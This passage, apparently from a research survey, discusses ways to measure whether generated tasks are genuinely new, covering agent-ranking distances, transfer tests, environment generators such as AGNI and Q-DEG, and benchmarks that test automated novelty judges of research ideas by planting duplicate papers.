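Suppose five walkers attempt a flat meadow, a flat snowfield and a field with stumps. The snowfield differs from the meadow only in colour, which the walkers can't see. Scores are clipped to between 0 and 100.

| Walker | Meadow score | Meadow rank | Snowfield score | Snowfield rank | Stumps score | Stumps rank |
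|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 112 | 0.5 | 108 | 0.5 | −40 | −0.5 |
| B | 75 | 0.25 | 77 | 0.25 | 30 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 45 | 0.25 |
| D | 45 | −0.25 | 47 | −0.25 | 20 | −0.25 |
| E | 30 | −0.5 | 31 | −0.5 | 80 | 0.5 |

Clipping turns 112 and 108 into 100 and −40 into 0, which leaves the order unchanged. The walkers rank in the same order on the meadow and the snowfield, so the distance between those two tasks is 0. The distance between the meadow and the stumps is √(1² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.46. The largest possible distance with five walkers is 1.58, which occurs when their order on one task is the reverse of their order on the other.

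PATA-EC took 82.4% more computation than the hand-designed measure to produce equally varied and difficult obstacle courses of the original kind. But it also let Wang and colleagues use courses with irregular ground that no short list of settings can describe.

### When rankings mislead

Two different tasks can rank agents alike. This was less of a problem for POET because its walkers were specialists, and no single walker could handle most of the first 80 courses in a run. Language models that are good at one thing tend to be good at many others. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, each with two sets of agent software, on 54 benchmarks. A single factor of general ability explained most of the variation in scores. Every benchmark outside a chosen set of 12 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one in the set.

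*BenchScope* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, across 4,576 models. PATA-EC would probably treat the two as near-repeats. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), however, warns that benchmarks in different fields can correlate highly without testing similar things. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (2025) defines redundancy by rank correlation. That makes sense for someone who wants to rank models with fewer tests, but two tasks that rank agents alike can still teach them different skills.

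If every agent fails a task, clipping gives them all the same score. If tied agents share the average rank, which is 0, then any two impossible tasks have a distance of 0, however different they are. Each is 0.79 from the meadow, so the first one to arrive looks fairly new. POET avoids this by discarding courses that are too hard or too easy before it measures novelty. Every agent may also fail because the task is broken, which is why Shi and colleagues' reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks. In four of the tasks, the scoring program waited for simulated events that never happened, so every attempt timed out.

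Noise is a problem because ranks ignore the size of the gaps between scores. If five agents are equally good and their scores vary by a point from run to run, two runs of the same task rank them in unrelated orders, typically about 1.1 apart. A repeat run shows how much of the distance is noise, as it does with programs.

Agents can also react to a task's wording. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested solvers on 360 planning tasks, such as stacking blocks, and then on the same tasks with every name replaced by a random string. Classical planners, search programs that ignore the meaning of names, solved the same number both times. The language models solved fewer of the renamed tasks, except for GPT-3.5, which had solved none of the originals. The table applies PATA-EC's ranking to the five solvers that did best on the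 original tasks, treating each set of 360 as one task.

| Solver | Original: solved | Original: rank | Scrambled: solved | Scrambled: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 0.5 | 231 | 0.25 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 0.25 | 234 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 0 | 203 | −0.25 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | −0.25 | 227 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | −0.5 | 152 | −0.5 |

The distance is 0.5, nearly a third of the maximum, although only the names changed. With just the three language models, the order stays the same and the distance is 0, even though GPT-5 lost a quarter of its successes. The result therefore depends on which agents take part.

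In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the terms in block-stacking problems in stages. A language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with every term renamed, although the shortest solutions stayed the same. The model never refused a problem, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or impossible in the current state. A novelty test can allow for this effect of wording by rewording the old task several times and checking whether the candidate task changes the agents' results more than the rewordings do.

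### Trying an old skill on the new task

A more direct check is to take an agent trained on the old task and run it on the new one without further training. If an agent trained to walk across a meadow can already cross a snowfield, it would learn little from training on the snowfield. The result also depends on which task the agent was trained on, since an agent trained on stumps might manage the meadow even if the meadow-trained agent trips over the first stump.

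POET regularly tests other walkers on each course to find a better one. The original version replaced the course's walker in about 50% of cases, and Wang and colleagues took this to mean that many replacements were false positives. They then required a newcomer to beat the best of the current walker's last five scores, both immediately and after a little training. Replacements fell to 22%, and the courses remained as varied and difficult as before. A novelty check based on a single run would also be prone to false positives, because the run might be lucky.

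Failure on the new task is weaker evidence, because an agent can fail for superficial reasons. Faldor and colleagues note that a robot trained in one environment may do badly in another that differs only in colour. It therefore helps to measure how quickly the agent recovers. *NovelGym* (2024) defines the impact of a novelty as the immediate drop in an agent's success rate, and separately measures its performance after it has adapted. If an agent's success rate falls from 90% to 30% but returns to 90% after 1,000 attempts, while an untrained agent needs 100,000 to reach that level, most of the old skill still applies.

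Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, build a transfer check into a task generator called AGNI. It makes variants of tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line:

1. A language model studies successful solutions to a task and lists what they take for granted, for example that a certain folder is writable.
2. AGNI changes the environment so that one of these assumptions fails, perhaps by making the folder read-only. The instruction and the success test stay the same.
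3. It keeps the variant only if the old reference solution fails and an adapted one succeeds.
4. GPT-5.5 must also solve the variant at least once, and a model checks that its successful attempts really dealt with the change.

On 140 pairs of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% on the originals to 53.4% on the variants, even though a novelty judge that saw only the instructions would find the two tasks in each pair identical. Telling the models what had changed recovered a substantial part of the loss, so some of the difficulty was in working out what was wrong.

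Step 3 would be too lenient on its own. Renaming an input file can break a fixed solution that contains the old name, but any competent agent would look for the new one. Step 4 still accepts that variant if the agent adjusts to the new name, so AGNI shows that the variant required some adaptation, but not that it required a new skill.

### Does training on the new task help elsewhere?

To test whether a task teaches anything useful, an experimenter could train two copies of an agent for the same length of time, one on the old tasks alone and one on the old tasks plus the new one, and then test both on tasks that neither has seen. The effect of a single task may be too small to detect, so studies usually test whole collections of tasks.

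When Singh and colleagues added AGNI's variants to an agent's training, the agent got better at variants it had not trained on and at ordinary tasks. This is good evidence that the variants were useful as a group, though some could still have been repeats.

*Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) compared ways of choosing practice levels for an agent in a grid world. One was novelty, judged against the situations and actions the agent had already experienced. Another was regret, an estimate of how far the agent fell short of the best possible score. On eight unseen levels, combining the two gave the best results with both training methods. Novelty alone clearly beat regret alone with one method but did slightly worse with the other, so an unfamiliar level isn't always the most useful one to practise.

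*LLM-POET* (Aki, Ikeda and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to design the environments in a POET-style search. The agents' performance gain was 34% larger than with Enhanced POET's generator. Aki and colleagues suggest that the agents learned more diverse skills. But the environments were also more complex, and practice on harder tasks could have helped without more variety.

### Q-DEG and a robot's first impression

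Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, sort environments by a robot's internal response to them. Their system, Q-DEG, looks for varied settings in which a robot often fails a task it can normally do, such as picking up a bowl. A model controls the robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Q-DEG keeps the instruction fixed and changes 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the lighting and the colours.

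The robot attempts the task four times in each environment. Q-DEG records the model's internal activations just before its first action, averages them over the four attempts and compresses them to two numbers. These numbers place the environment in one of 10,000 cells, and the search gets credit for high failure rates in many different cells. An environment where all four attempts fail gets no credit, which keeps impossible settings from counting as discoveries.

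Zhao and colleagues call these activations the model's "first impression" of an environment. They come from the robot's controller, but they don't record what the robot does next. A new background colour could change the activations without changing the robot's movements, and two environments that look alike at the start could cause different mistakes later. The two numbers also capture only about half the variation in the activations.

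Q-DEG's environments were more varied than those from random changes or from a search that only maximised failure. But Zhao and colleagues measured this variety by comparing images of the starting scenes, so the result concerns appearance. They also measured what the robot learned, which is a stronger test. They trained each model on its own successful attempts in the environments each method had found, then tested it on the standard tasks and on environments held back from all three methods. The table shows the average success rate over these four test sets.

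| Robot model | No extra training | Random changes | Failure search | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52.2% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 70.1% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| π0.5 | 67.2% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

Q-DEG had the best average for every model, and some of the gains carried over to environments found by other methods. In the environments found by the failure search, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 75.8% of the time after training with Q-DEG, compared with 48.3% after training on the failure search's own discoveries. π0.5 did worse there with Q-DEG, succeeding 58.0% of the time compared with 69.2%. Success on the standard tasks also fell slightly with Q-DEG, for example from 98.4% to 95.6% for π0.5.

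If the goal is to collect different skills, picking up the same bowl under a different lamp is a surface variant. These robots still benefited from the practice, just as OMNI's agent could learn from synonyms.

### No direct comparison with language-model verdicts

No study appears to have compared language models' novelty verdicts with agent-based measures on the same tasks. Dai and colleagues came close. In their system, the evolving models attempt the tasks that the novelty judge has accepted, which gives a record of which models pass and fail. They use these records to choose models with different strengths, but they don't report whether tasks judged novel also produce different patterns of passes and failures across the models.

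Removing a single component, such as the novelty filter or the step that randomly alters models, lowered the share of benchmark questions that at least one chosen model could answer by roughly 0.4 to 1.2%. The filter seems to help a little, but this result doesn't show how many tasks it classified correctly. Three experts rated a sample of 47 tasks and described the task as unlike standard benchmarks in 68.9% of their ratings, but a task can be unlike any benchmark and still repeat another task in the archive.

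A direct comparison would pair each candidate with its nearest neighbour in the archive and run the same agents on both several times. Like an audit by people, it would have to include rejected candidates. Suppose that for 30 of 100 accepted candidates, the agents' ranking differs from their ranking on the neighbour by no more than noise would produce. Some of the 30 could still be new tasks that happen to favour the same agents. Training an agent on each neighbour and testing it on the candidate would help to separate the new tasks from the repeats.

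## Testing judges of ideas with planted duplicates

Carrying out a research idea can take months, but researchers can test a novelty judge much sooner. They add a copy of a paper to the reference pool and check whether the paper's novelty score falls. The score should fall whatever it was before, so nobody has to decide how novel the paper is.

Liu and Zhai (2026) built a benchmark on this principle in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*. They took 100 papers from each of ten AI research topics, such as drug discovery and code generation. Each paper's pool contains the titles and abstracts of earlier papers on its topic.

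### Three ways to plant a repeat

Let P be a paper, C its pool, and s(P, C) the novelty score that a system gives P when it compares P with C. Liu and Zhai require the score to fall after each of these changes:

- Exact copy: s(P, C ∪ {P}) < s(P, C). The pool now also contains P itself.
- Paraphrase: s(P, C ∪ {P′}) < s(P, C). The pool now also contains P′, a version of P that a language model has completely reworded.
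- Scattered claims: s(P, C_f) < s(P, C). In the pool C_f, a share f of P's claims appear in reworded form, each in a different paper.

For the scattered claims, a language model splits P's title and abstract into about seven statements and rewords them. Liu and Zhai then add each statement to the end of another paper's abstract, starting with the papers whose wording is most like P's. If P introduces a dataset of road signs and shows that a model can read them in fog, the statement about the dataset might go into one pool paper's abstract and the statement about fog into another's.

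A system passes the test on a paper if the score falls, and fails if the score rises or stays the same. A system whose scores moved at random would pass about half the time. The table gives the pass rates of five systems, averaged over the topics. Liu and Zhai ran the AI Scientist's judge on only three topics because of its cost.

| System | What it compares | Exact copy | Paraphrase | A quarter of the claims |
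|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | Embeddings of titles and abstracts | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| NovaScore | Individual claims | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| AI Scientist's judge | The paper and its search results | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| RAG-Novelty | The paper and two averages | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| AutoResearchClaw's gate | Keywords and titles | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

### How the comparison causes the failures

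The minimum-distance measure scores a paper by the distance from its embedding to the nearest one in the pool. An exact copy brings this distance to zero, and a paraphrase is usually closer than any other paper. Scattered claims have less effect. If the nearest paper is at 0.23 and a planted claim moves another paper from 0.30 to 0.27, the minimum is still 0.23 and the score doesn't change. Nearly all the measure's failures at 25% coverage were ties of this kind. Spreading the rest of the claims over more papers lowered the average score only from 0.211 to 0.206, but putting them all into one paper lowered it to 0.187.

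NovaScore splits papers into claims and has a language model check whether claims in the pool already cover them. Its average score fell by the same amount whether the planted claims were in one paper or spread across many, so it does respond to coverage. But it often failed to match a reworded claim with the original, and it missed more than a quarter of the exact copies.

For the AI Scientist's judge, Liu and Zhai used the probability the model assigned to "novel" as the score. In 30% of cases, the score rose after they added an exact copy. The judge's search may have missed the copy, and the model's answers also vary between calls. If the score always falls when the judge detects the copy and is otherwise equally likely to rise or fall, a 70% pass rate means that the judge detected only 40% of the copies. Finding more papers doesn't guarantee a better verdict, since Sternlicht and colleagues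 found that retrieved papers can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

RAG-Novelty retrieves the ten most similar papers but gives its language model only their average similarity and average date, along with the title and abstract of the paper being judged. If ten neighbours each have a similarity of 0.60 and an exact copy replaces one of them, the average rises only to 0.64. The model outputs a whole number from 1 to 10, and in 53% of cases that number didn't change when Liu and Zhai added an exact copy.

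The gate in AutoResearchClaw, a system for automated research, uses no language model. It calculates:

similarity = 0.7 × keyword overlap + 0.3 × title similarity

Keyword overlap is the number of shared keywords divided by the number of distinct keywords across both texts. The novelty score is 1 minus the highest similarity, but the gate ignores any paper with a similarity below 0.25. An exact copy has a similarity of 1. If a paraphrase shares 12 of its 30 keywords with a 30-keyword original, the overlap is 12/48, or 0.25. With a title similarity of 0.4, the combined similarity is 0.295, which is enough to count. A paper that contains one planted claim might have a keyword overlap of 0.1 and a title similarity of 0.2. Its combined similarity of 0.13 is below the cut-off, so the novelty score stays at 1.

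Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to repetition, so the test needs controls. When Liu and Zhai planted another paper's claims in the same places, the minimum-distance scores stayed the same on average, so the earlier falls reflected coverage of P. The tournament from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's idea generator ranks papers by asking a model which of two was accepted at a conference. It failed a similar control. On code generation, P's rank worsened in 71% of cases after Liu and Zhai added a copy, and in 73% after they added an unrelated paper.

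### Other changes to the pool

A paper should look more novel when compared with work from a distant field than with work from its own. When Liu and Zhai swapped the comparison pools, scores rose for every paper under minimum distance and for 89% under the AI Scientist's judge, but for only 29% under RAG-Novelty. The first two methods had more trouble detecting the removal of only the earlier papers that a paper cites, which are the close predecessors a deployed judge has to compare an idea with. Minimum distance passed this test 59% of the time and the AI Scientist's judge 64%.

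No system handled time well. A paper P should look less novel next to work that appeared after it, since some of that work builds on it. Minimum distance gave P a lower novelty score against later papers than against the newest earlier ones in only 42% of cases. The rate was still only 48% when at least one of the later papers cited P, so later papers not using P's ideas does not fully explain the failures.

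### Comparing contributions one at a time

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, describe a system that judges each contribution of a paper separately:

1. A language model extracts up to three contributions and writes several differently worded search queries for each.
2. The system keeps up to ten relevant earlier papers per contribution.
3. The model compares the new paper with each earlier one in a separate call, and decides whether the earlier paper refutes the claim to novelty.
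4. To support a refutation, it must quote matching passages from both papers. The system checks that the quotations occur in the texts and withdraws the refutation if they don't.

The last step keeps the model from inventing earlier work. It can also cause false-novel verdicts, because a correct refutation fails if the model misquotes its evidence. OpenNovelty's designers chose this trade-off because they consider a false accusation more harmful to authors than a missed repeat. Someone running a search who wants to keep repeats out of the archive might choose differently. OpenNovelty also warns that its system can't reliably compare mathematical formulas and doesn't analyse figures.

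OpenNovelty produces no overall score, so Liu and Zhai checked whether its report named the planted paper as related work or as evidence against novelty. They used about 50 papers on each of two topics. The reports named every exact copy, 96–100% of the paraphrases and 76–78% of the papers with scattered claims. The 99 control runs produced no false detections, but this was an easy test because their pools contained no planted paper to name.

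The share of contributions that OpenNovelty marked as refuted is better evidence. That share was 12% in the control runs and 98–99% with an exact copy in the pool. Some of the refutations in the control runs may be correct, since even a good paper can overclaim. The method takes a lot of computation, though, using about half a million tokens (word fragments that a model reads or writes) per paper.

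Searching for parts of a paper separately also helped in a plagiarism-detection contest. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes 200 generated papers that each merge two to four real ones. Teams had to find the sources among 100,000 articles. The best team used each sentence as a separate query and found 85% of the sources in its first ten results. In that team's tests, single sentences worked better as queries than longer passages or the whole document.

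The pool was far larger than Liu and Zhai's, but the organisers chose generated papers whose sources were still traceable. The contest also measured only whether teams found the sources, not whether a judge would then have called the paper a repeat.

### Earlier work that reviewers named

Liu and Zhai also looked for real cases in which a reviewer disputed a paper's novelty by naming earlier work. They found 197 pairs of reviewed and earlier papers in ICLR reviews from 2022 and 2023. The reviewed paper's score should be lower when the pool includes the earlier paper.

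Minimum distance passed for only 50 pairs (25%). The other 147 were exact ties, because adding Y changes the minimum only if Y is closer to A than every other paper, and Y was typically about the eighth closest. Averaging over the 20 nearest papers would include Y in more than half the pairs, but it would also weaken the signal from an exact copy, as it does in RAG-Novelty.

NovaScore's score fell on 47 pairs, rose on 47 and stayed the same on 103, which is what random movement would produce.

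Some of the pairs may be wrong. A language model extracted them from the reviews, and another model audited 50 of them, classifying 86% as real disputes with the correct earlier paper. Liu and colleagues, who later introduced ClaimNov, had people check 100 pairs from a similar collection. By majority vote, only 40 were both real disputes and matched to the correct paper. Even a correct pair may not be a surface variant, because reviewers also object to small advances on earlier work.

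### Taking the original away again

A judge that rejects a planted copy might have rejected the idea even without the original to compare it with, so Liu and colleagues tested each of their 380 disguised papers twice, with and without the original in the pool. They also tested 400 generated ideas that researchers later carried out at least in part. All the checks in the table except AutoResearchClaw's gate used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the final verdict.

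| Check | Disguised papers rejected, original present | Rejected, original removed | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| Si, Yang and Hashimoto's filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |

Si, Yang and Hashimoto's filter caught every planted copy, but it rejected almost as many ideas when there was no duplicate to find. It compares an idea with five papers, one at a time, and rejects it at the first match. If each comparison had an independent 20% chance of a false match, the filter would reject about two-thirds of new ideas. The filter removed very few proposals in its original setting, so its strictness depends on the model and the pool.

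The AI Scientist's check also did much better at catching copies than it did in Liu and Zhai's benchmark, where it used GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, and had to search a much larger pool.

ClaimNov also caught fewer planted duplicates when the pool was larger. Of 40 papers with the heaviest disguise, it caught 35 with about 20 papers in the pool and 28 with about 200.

Planted copies may also be easier to recognise than repeats that a generator produces by itself. Liu and colleagues had a model look for such repeats among 3,000 generated ideas, and people then checked 15 of its matches and confirmed nine as already done. A version of ClaimNov that always retrieved ten claims rejected only one of those nine. A simpler judge that read the eight nearest abstracts rejected seven of them, but it also rejected three of the six ideas that people considered new.

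Nine ideas are too few for a reliable error rate, and the comparison favours the simpler judge because the model that selected the ideas had read the same abstracts. Still, one in nine is far below the 97% of planted copies that ClaimNov caught. A disguised paper keeps all of its source's main contributions, while a generated idea may repeat the central method but combine it with different claims. Estimating how many repeats get into an archive therefore requires some repeats from the generator itself.

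### The trap in reviewers' scores

Instead of planting copies, one can compare a judge's scores with those of human reviewers. Liu and Zhai tried this with ICLR papers from 2022 and 2023, when reviewers rated technical and empirical novelty separately. For each rating, they chose the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring papers on which reviewers agreed.

RAG-Novelty usually gave a paper the same score or a higher one after an exact copy of it was added to the pool, even though it agreed with reviewers far more than any other system did. Its rank correlation with the reviewers' scores was 0.69 for technical novelty and 0.58 for empirical novelty, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. No other system's correlation was above 0.18.

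Liu and Zhai then replaced each paper's retrieved evidence with another paper's. The correlations barely changed, at 0.68 and 0.58. RAG-Novelty's agreement with reviewers therefore came from the title and abstract, not from a comparison with earlier work.

The model was probably judging general quality. In the technical sample, the conference accepted 88 of the 100 papers with high novelty scores but only one of the 100 with low scores. A judge that recognises strong abstracts will therefore seem to recognise novelty. The model is less likely to have relied on memory of particular papers. GPT-5-mini, the model behind RAG-Novelty in this test, still predicted acceptance well from reworded abstracts, and it named the conference for only about 1% of papers.

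Liu and Zhai also point out that the correlation disappeared among accepted papers. That is weaker evidence than the swap, because 88 of the 89 accepted papers in the technical sample came from the high-scoring group. With so little variation left in the reviewers' scores, even a good judge of novelty might show no correlation.

Swapping the retrieved papers for the wrong ones is an easy check for any judge that uses retrieval. If its scores match people's judgments just as well after the swap, the match is not evidence that the judge can find repeats.

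### What a pass leaves open

Liu and Zhai present their tests as necessary conditions, so a system that passes them all could still be a poor judge. One reason is that the tests check only the direction of a change in score. A system passes if its score falls from 0.90 to 0.89 after someone plants an exact copy, but a gate that admits everything above 0.50 would still admit the copy. AutoResearchClaw's score fell for 60% of Liu and Zhai's paraphrases, yet in Liu and colleagues' test its gate rejected none of the 100 paraphrased papers.

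A language model also retains work from its training, which testers cannot remove from the pool. If the model can already identify an idea as old, planting a copy adds no information, and the idea's score may rightly stay the same. The test would count this as a failure. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by disguising papers that appeared after the judge's training data ended, but testing newer models will require newer papers.

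Some results also depend on how Liu and Zhai adapted the systems. They redirected searches to their own pools and turned the AI Scientist's yes-or-no verdict into a probability. SemNovel, another system in the benchmark, places papers on a two-dimensional map and was designed for millions of them. It redrew the map for every pool, so distances from different pools weren't comparable. It passed the test with a distant field on 0–40% of papers, depending on the topic, but on 99–100% when Liu and Zhai kept the map fixed.

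### Carrying out the ideas

A slower test is to carry out an idea and evaluate the result. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea within their preferred topics. The 24 generated ideas and 19 human ones came from the earlier study in which experts had rated generated ideas as more novel. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

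| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Generated ideas, before | Generated ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

All four ratings fell significantly more for generated ideas than for human ideas. Generated ideas no longer led in novelty, but the remaining difference was too small to show that human ideas were more novel.

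Changes to the ideas don't seem to explain the drop. The researchers could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method. In six projects, all based on generated ideas, they used an automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human participants, but leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions. All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of research.

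The lower novelty ratings don't show that the generated ideas were disguised copies, because nobody searched for the ideas' sources. Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the finished papers paid much more attention to results and experimental design than reviewers of the proposals had. If disappointing results also lowered the novelty ratings, the reviewers were mixing novelty with quality, the same problem that made RAG-Novelty look good. They may also have understood the ideas better once they saw them worked out in full, and we can't separate these explanations using the scores.

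Good results wouldn't prove that an idea is new either, because a method that works will still work under a new name if it is implemented faithfully. But implementing an idea produces code, which researchers can compare with code for a suspected source. Gupta and Pruthi's experts traced the "resonance graph" proposal to an earlier paper, for example. Researchers could run the code for both on the same set of answers and check whether the resulting tables of similarities match.
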